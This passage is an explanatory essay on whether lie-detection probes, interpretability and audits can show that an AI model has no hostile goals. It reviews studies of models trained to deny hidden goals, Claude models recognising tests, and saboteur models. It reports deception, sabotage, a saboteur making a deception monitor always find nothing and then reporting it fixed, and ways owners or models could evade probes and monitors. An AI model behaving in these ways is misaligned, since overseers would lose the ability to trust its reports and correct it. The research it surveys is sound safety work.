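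*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) took that approach, and probes did little better than chance in many of its settings. However, Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check that gave a different result for 34% of the "lie" labels in one setting. Some of the supposed lies may have been ordinary mistakes, which a good probe should not flag.

Older models can also be confused about themselves. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and it wrongly confessed in four cases, including to having a hidden objective. The open copy of Anthropic's model with a hidden objective admitted to a "hidden objective" and denied having a "secret objective", but also said it had a secret objective to take over the world, which was false. It is hard to say what such a model believes, and therefore whether its denials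 are lies.

### Models that know what they are denying

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built models whose beliefs are easier to establish. They trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each version has one of seven hidden behaviours, which it mentions in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) but denies in its answer.

One version assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word forms. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does and then says that it doesn't. On questions unlike those in training, the versions built on the newer Qwen model used the gender they had been taught in 78% of cases on average, so they had learned more than a fixed response to one question.

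The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, an Apollo-style probe had a median score of 0.85, and the detectors generally did better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the same kind of probe fell to 0.52. A new probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie in the last message?" fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible there.

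The threshold was part of the problem. The Apollo-style probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so it usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers. But the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary conversations, and that threshold barely separated lies from honest answers.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools but cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. The deal in the example requires 99% confidence.

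They also describe a circularity in all such tests. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something other than what it says, which is a form of lie detection. The tests therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and the error rate may be much higher for lies that no method can yet expose.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Four months later, a probe did much better on several of the same models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained it to detect knowing falsehoods. An answer contains a knowing falsehood if it makes at least one statement that the model believes to be false at that point in the conversation. The statement may happen to be true, and the model need not intend to deceive anyone. The researchers say that a model believes a claim if any one of these holds:

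1. The conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool.
2. The model makes the claim when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and contradicts it only under a pressure or incentive that its training would lead one to expect it to give in to.
3. The model did well in training that required it to absorb the claim.

Under the first criterion, a falsehood can be labeled from the transcript alone, so the researchers could assemble 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing falsehoods, without knowing any model's hidden goals. Most take an existing question and answer and add a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer and the reply can each be honest or false, in any combination, so a false first answer doesn't reveal whether the reply is false. Other transcripts come from games of deception and models under pressure to lie. The researchers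 estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

Their most powerful probe, which they call axial, reads six layers of the target and every token of the last question and answer. These activations form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The probe works as follows:

1. It compresses the activation in each cell to 256 numbers.
2. Each cell takes in information from earlier tokens at the same layer.
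3. Each cell takes in information from the other layers at the same token.
4. After four rounds of steps 2 and 3, the probe outputs a single score.

This probe has about 7.6 million weights for the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 31,000 for six linear probes. It can use patterns that span multiple layers or tokens.

To test a denial, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation. They score it once with the reply "Yes." and once with "No.", then subtract the second score from the first. This cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally. The approach also works for monitoring agents, where the best probes detected secret side tasks with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly better than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions (0.977).

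### The same denial from two models

The key test used seven models from the UK institute and an eighth that Hollinsworth and colleagues built. The eighth steers people who ask about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company. To build it, the researchers gave one copy of a model written instructions to promote Bird Labs and deny doing so. They then trained a second copy, which did not see the instructions, to match the first copy's outputs. This training put the goal into the second copy's weights.

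The goal applies only when a line in the prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The model recommended Bird Labs in response to 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise customers and to none from free users. It denied the goal in all 92 valid interrogations by enterprise users. The interrogators' scripts included a claim that kidnappers would free a child only if AI systems proved transparent. Yet the model revealed the goal in 99 of 100 attempts when the user gave a secret password, so it was able to state the goal it had denied.

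In the paired test, the Bird Labs model and another model both denied having the same goal, but only the Bird Labs model was lying. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so nothing in the remaining text revealed which denials were lies. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. It did about as well when all the denials came from the Bird Labs model and only some were lies, so it was not simply recognising which model it was reading.

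In the running example, a clean result from such a test leaves a chance of hostility of

(0.10 × 0.06) / (0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 0.006 / 0.879 ≈ 0.7%.

This is below the 1% threshold. If a successful deal is worth 1, a counterparty that went ahead on such results would gain about 0.32 per deal on average.

However, the 94% is a share of one model's denials, and the results for the other seven models are much worse. The counterparty needs to know how often the probe works across hostile systems. The table shows how well the probe distinguished each model's lies about its own goal from its honest denials of other goals. The last column assumes that every hostile target is like the model in that row.

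| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | Chance of hostility after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 0.997 | 94% | 0.7% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 5.4% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 5.6% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 42% | 6.2% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 6.7% |
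| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 7.8% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 8.6% |
| Gets maths wrong on purpose in English | 0.63 | 5% | 9.7% |

Only the Bird Labs model falls below the threshold. The probe missed five out of six of the self-promoting model's lies, despite an AUROC of 0.90. Even these results may overstate how well the probe detects lies, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that were clear from the chain of thought.

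The probe also added little to what the target's own outputs reveal. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared how likely it was to reply "No" with how likely it was to reply "Yes". This measure had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight models, the same as the axial probe. An activation oracle did slightly better, with 0.94.

The probe did poorly on the model that gets maths wrong, possibly because the model was not representing its behaviour when it denied it. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the researchers gave the model a maths question, let it answer wrongly and then asked about the behaviour. This method improved the results for all eight models, but a counterparty can use it only if it can provoke the behaviour it is worried about, which it cannot do if it fears, for example, that the target will rob its computing centre.

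### Why the results differ from the earlier study

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe with the best one from the earlier study under similar conditions. On the seven models shared by both studies, their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the older probe had 0.75. When they trained linear probes on the new transcripts but let each read only one of the four deeper layers, the medians were between 0.74 and 0.86. So at least about half of the improvement seems to come from reading more of the activations.

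The researchers did not separate the effects of the remaining differences. The older probe was trained only on answers about which country a city is in. The older results also average over versions built on two Qwen models, while the newer ones use only the more recent Qwen.

The two studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Across the eight models, the new probe caught a median of 40% of lies with 2% false alarms, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. Cooney and colleagues reported 0.65 for their best probe. The comparison is rough because the questions and thresholds differed, but the new probe seems to be much better at ranking answers than at reliably classifying each one as a lie or not.

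To set the probe's threshold, a counterparty would also need denials from the target that it knows to be honest. It could get these by asking about absurd goals, such as filling the world with paperclips, but honest denials of more plausible goals might score differently.

### Goals the target does not know about

A probe of this kind can reveal a target's goals only as accurately as the target itself understands them. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model to have bad goals that it could not report even if it were honest. For example, an agent might have learned to copy any customer list it comes across without representing this as something it does. It would sincerely deny having the goal, and the probe would correctly classify the denial as honest.

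They also argue that this may matter less for the worst cases, because a model that pursues a plan across many separate conversations without getting caught probably has to know what the plan is. This seems right for an agent that prepares a theft over several months, but much less so for one that takes an opportunity when it arises.

A model's self-knowledge can also depend on the context, as the Bird Labs model shows. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, even though the same weights would promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character that talks to free users may "believe" it has no such goal. The router view of personas implies that even if one character sincerely denies having a goal, another may still have it.

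### Choosing the questions

A target can mislead a probe's user without saying anything false. If asked "Did your owner tell you to copy our files?", an agent that came up with the plan itself can truthfully say no. Requiring yes-or-no answers prevents some evasion, but every specific question leaves gaps, just as a list of forbidden actions does.

A general question such as "Do you have any hidden goal?" would leave fewer gaps, but the test of the eight models gives no error rate for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed 153 of their 700 questions because they were too general or covered more than one goal. All eight models would be lying if they denied having any hidden goal, so there would have been no honest denials to compare with the lies.

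Asking about many specific goals produces more false alarms. If the counterparty asks 20 questions, each with an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, about 46% of harmless targets will fail at least one. If two harmless agents test each other the same way, both will pass only about 30% of the time. But probe results are easy to share, because two agents that run the same probe on the same activations should get the same score.

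### Goals that form later

A target may have no hostile goal when it answers and acquire one later. The counterparty could ask the target what it would do in future, for instance whether it would copy the files if the audits stopped. The probe might then show that the target believes its prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

Probes take so little compute that the questions can be repeated throughout the deal. Repeating them would help if the target changed its plans well before it acted, but by then the counterparty would already have opened its machines.

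### When the owner prepares the target

Nobody trained the models in either study to evade the probes, so the 94% result may not apply to a model that has been trained to do so. A hostile owner could train one using the transcripts and probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues have released, as it could with AuditBench's tools.

The owner might not need to hide the lie from the probe if it could make the target believe the denial. Training the Bird Labs model to have a goal in one context but not in another had that effect, and one line of the prompt determined whether it had the goal. The owner could keep such a line out of everything the counterparty sees and add it once the deal begins. Unless the instructions stayed fixed throughout the deal, the counterparty would have to ask its questions in every context that might bring out the goal.

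Results on lies that nobody planted for an experiment are somewhat encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on models developed in China that sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. For all but the smallest model, the AUROC was at least 0.98. But the researchers used only answers that were clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, leaving out between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The models' developers also had no reason to make these falsehoods hard for a probe to detect.

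A capable target could distort the results without its owner's help. Cooney and colleagues point out that if a model recognises that a lie detector is being tested, it might tell lies that are easy to catch and save subtler ones for real use. The detector would then look better in the trial than it is.

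## What developers can say about their own models

A developer examining its own model has the weights, the training data and as much time as it wants. It also knows that no rival owner has prepared the model for the inspection. A counterparty would have less access, less time and less assurance, so developers' conclusions about their own models' goals are roughly the most a counterparty could hope to learn today. The comparison isn't exact, because developers want to release their models and choose what to publish about them.

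Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes a long safety document, called a system card, with each major model.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was not good news, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

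Anthropic's interpretability researchers therefore tried to weaken this recognition by steering, the same kind of edit that had made the maze network less likely to go for the cheese. They took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model took the real tests. With this edit, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

Running more of the original tests would not have revealed this, because the model would have kept recognising them. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the edit only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because the edit itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work, and, as with the maze network, it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed.

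The method is simple enough for a counterparty with the weights to copy. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods, including sparse autoencoders. Steering made a behavioural test harder for the model to recognise, but it did not read the model's goals, and the examiners still learned about the model from its behaviour. An owner who expected steering might also train a model to recognise tests in a way that steering does not affect.

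### How often a model suspects a test

In later assessments, researchers tried to measure evaluation awareness directly, for example by applying activation readers to Claude Opus 4.6. The latest system card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

For this card, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had internally treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

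These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026). Cheema finds the card's wording confusing and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour. A model that thinks it is being tested might refuse a bribe because someone could be watching, or take a reckless shortcut because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real, and the 43% would include both cases.

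The objection seems right, and it matters more to a counterparty than to most readers of a system card. In about 430 of 1,000 audit transcripts, the model's choices would depend partly on its belief that it was being tested. If the counterparty discarded those and judged the model on the other 570, it would probably lose many of the transcripts it cared about, because a staged chance to rob a rival's computing centre is likely to look like a test.

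It would be better to know how much the model's behaviour changes with its belief about whether it is being tested. cheema calls a model evaluation-invariant if this belief makes no difference to its behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be consistent in this way, though it may notice tests. The results of behavioural tests on a fully invariant model could be taken at face value. The change from 0% to 8% in Sonnet 4.5 was a rough measure of how far that model was from invariance.

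### What the assessments conclude about goals

None of Anthropic's headline conclusions certifies a model's goals. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. This measure counts actions such as deceiving people or helping a user misuse the model.

The system card for Mythos 5 uses interpretability to examine the model's motives. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic says its analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that they were transgressive. This is useful because a model that knowingly breaks a rule is more worrying than one that makes a mistake. But the researchers were explaining behaviour they had already seen, which is the easier task for current tools.

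The closest statement to a claim about goals is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the assessment, Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but did not call the remaining risk negligible. Yet interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The tools could therefore detect concealment during particular actions, but they did not show whether it came from a lasting goal.

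The same summary shows how a clean result can mislead a developer. Before making Mythos Preview available in its internal agent tools, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for a team to assess the model in about a dozen ways. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals in that time, but it missed the most concerning behaviours.

Anthropic's risk reports instead assess how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Its Pilot Sabotage Risk Report considered whether Claude models used inside the company might undermine the development of later models, for instance by inserting bugs or designing flawed experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. It cited the company's August 2026 Risk Report and greater uncertainty after incidents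 in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic revised its assessment in response to its models' behavior, even though it already had their weights.

The rating for the 5.2 models remained low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with it, but he says such ratings come down to an informal judgement after Anthropic has gathered a lot of data.

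| What Anthropic concluded | Models | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The level of misaligned behaviour is low | Mythos 5 | The model has a hostile goal that the tests did not bring out |
| The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals | Mythos Preview | The model has a goal that the search missed |
| The risk of catastrophic harm is low | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | The model has a hostile goal but little ability or opportunity to act on it |

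A counterparty could not easily use a rating of "low" in its own decision. The deal in the running example requires a chance of hostility below 1%, and the rating has no number attached. The rating also describes a different danger, since a model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe while its developer is watching might still copy a rival's customer list.

### Testing the audit

The pilot report cited Anthropic's pre-release audits of several Claude models as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such an audit would detect a saboteur.

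They made three saboteurs from a version of Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. They told a model to sabotage its work for Anthropic, collected its answers, and trained the saboteurs on those answers without the instructions. One saboteur was trained on examples of blatant sabotage and the other two on subtler ones. One of those two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations. The two benign models were the starting model and a copy of it trained on documents based on Claude's constitution.

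All three saboteurs sometimes did obvious damage, and none had been trained to hide it. For example, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them changed the functions that look for deception so that they always found nothing, then reported that the service was fixed.

The audit was a lighter version of the one Anthropic uses before a release. Petri, the automated program that also supplied reports for AuditBench, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

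Bowman put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%. He put it at less than 50% for the benign models.

The automated agent did much worse alone. Its overall report and average scores pointed to only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but these findings got lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An agent that keeps track of its worst findings might not need this help, and better agents have come out since. The automated agent would also have succeeded alone if the models had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less than any of the five.

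### Why the benign models were harder to judge

One clear act of sabotage can be enough to show that a model is malign, but showing that it is benign takes more than a single transcript. The auditor also had some reason to suspect the benign models, because one of them gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. He looked for more examples of clear sabotage but found none, and was left without an explanation for the report.

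The two verdicts would affect the deal between the computing centres very differently. Suppose the auditor had started by giving each model a 60% chance of being a saboteur, which was the actual share of saboteurs. Moving from 60% to 97% means the evidence favoured sabotage by about 22 to 1. Evidence that strong would raise the 10% chance of hostility in the running example to about 71%, and the counterparty would rightly refuse the deal.

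If the auditor's estimate fell from 60% to 50%, the evidence favoured innocence by only 1.5 to 1. In the running example, evidence of that strength would lower the chance of hostility from 10% to 6.9%. Lowering it below 1% would take evidence favouring innocence by more than 11 to 1, which would have moved the auditor from 60% to below 12%. "Less than 50%" could mean a figure that low, but it doesn't establish one.

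This is partly because the test was short. In a real audit, Anthropic would have followed up on the warning signs. The benign models were also stranger than the ones it releases. With more time, the auditor might well have become much more confident in them, but how confident he should be would still depend on how often the audit misses saboteurs. An audit that caught three out of three could still miss up to 63% of them (at 95% confidence), even if all saboteurs were as open as these.

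The auditor also judged the models by what they did and wrote, including private reasoning in some transcripts, without examining their weights or activations. The audit's success is therefore evidence for behavioural testing, but not evidence for or against interpretability.

In one transcript, a saboteur model refused an employee's unauthorised order to deploy a model outside the company, which is what Anthropic would want. In its reasoning, however, the saboteur wrote that it had a hidden goal of sabotage and that, if this was a test, refusing might gain it more freedom to do damage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

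Treutlein and colleagues say that models trained to hide their goals, or to sabotage only when certain that a situation is real, could be much harder to catch. So could models that sabotage by doing slightly poor work that looks like honest error. The audit shows that Anthropic would probably notice a model that sabotaged it openly, which is useful for a developer to know, but a counterparty has to worry mainly about the models that are harder to catch.

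### Could inspection ever clear a model?

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This is ambitious for a developer, which can fix each problem it finds and look again, but it might not be enough for a counterparty. If "most problems" meant that a test caught 75% of hostile systems and raised no false alarms, a system that passed in the running example would still have a 2.7% chance of being hostile. To be enough for the counterparty in that example, the test would have to catch about 91% of hostile systems.

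Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, summarises his view as being that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, but not the central one. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. Nanda does not expect anyone to understand enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

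His team changed direction accordingly. Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to "pragmatic" work on specific safety problems. The researchers said that progress on the ambitious goal had disappointed them, and gave several technical reasons:

- Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, sometimes spread across layers, which makes them hard to separate.
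- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment does not show clearly what the disabled part did.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave part of the activations unexplained, and this error shows no sign of going away.
- Agents now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold conversations with many turns, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network.

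Each of these obstacles hinders clearing a model more than finding a fault in one, because finding no fault tells us less when more of the network remains unexplained.

The team had also expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. This is a problem for a counterparty, which needs a method that still works in situations nobody has tested.

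The pragmatic approach measures progress by success on concrete tasks, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism or stopping a model from acting differently in tests. Google DeepMind treats the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example to follow because the researchers got a useful result while understanding very little of the network. That is a good reason for a developer to work this way, but most such tasks measure success at finding or changing something. Progress on certification would require a task that tests whether a method can clear harmless models while still catching hostile ones that somebody has prepared for it.

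The team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not claim that it is impossible. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that the bet is better than it looks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes his main example, a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata found that the neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. Researchers had treated such neurons as evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled.

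If most of the apparent tangles had explanations like this, much less of a network would remain unexplained. But one neuron in an old image network is weak evidence about language models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Even if that figure is off, nobody could now certify a frontier model by explaining all of its internals.

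*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

Google DeepMind's researchers stressed their disappointment with earlier work, while Lindsey mostly stresses the need for interpretability. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to predict how training will change a model.

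These are sensible priorities for a company that already runs the models. They also suggest that the two teams are not mainly working towards certification. Better monitoring might help a counterparty once a deal had begun, as reading a Sokoban network's plans would, but the counterparty would first have to decide whether to enter the deal.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Lindsey's other reason for the change is that models increasingly do their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

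The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier model to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that such monitors can catch it. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

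In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to warn of how audits, monitoring and investigations might all become less effective. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in AISI's own tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

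One of its tests used maths problems that models had to solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down has less need to write down a plan, although solving maths problems this way is different from plotting this way.

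The trend will be hard to reverse if it comes from the same changes that make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI acknowledges that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

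This makes conversations, staged scenarios and transcripts less informative to a counterparty. If the saboteur that refused the unauthorised order had reasoned silently, its transcript would have looked like that of a loyal model. Demand for white-box methods is likely to grow because they are the obvious way to look for what transcripts no longer contain.

AISI says, however, that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Losing visible reasoning also makes white-box methods harder to test. Cooney and colleagues, and later Hollinsworth and colleagues, could label a model's denial as a lie because its chain of thought admitted the truth. If models stop writing such admissions, researchers will have fewer known lies for checking their probes, even as they rely more on those probes.
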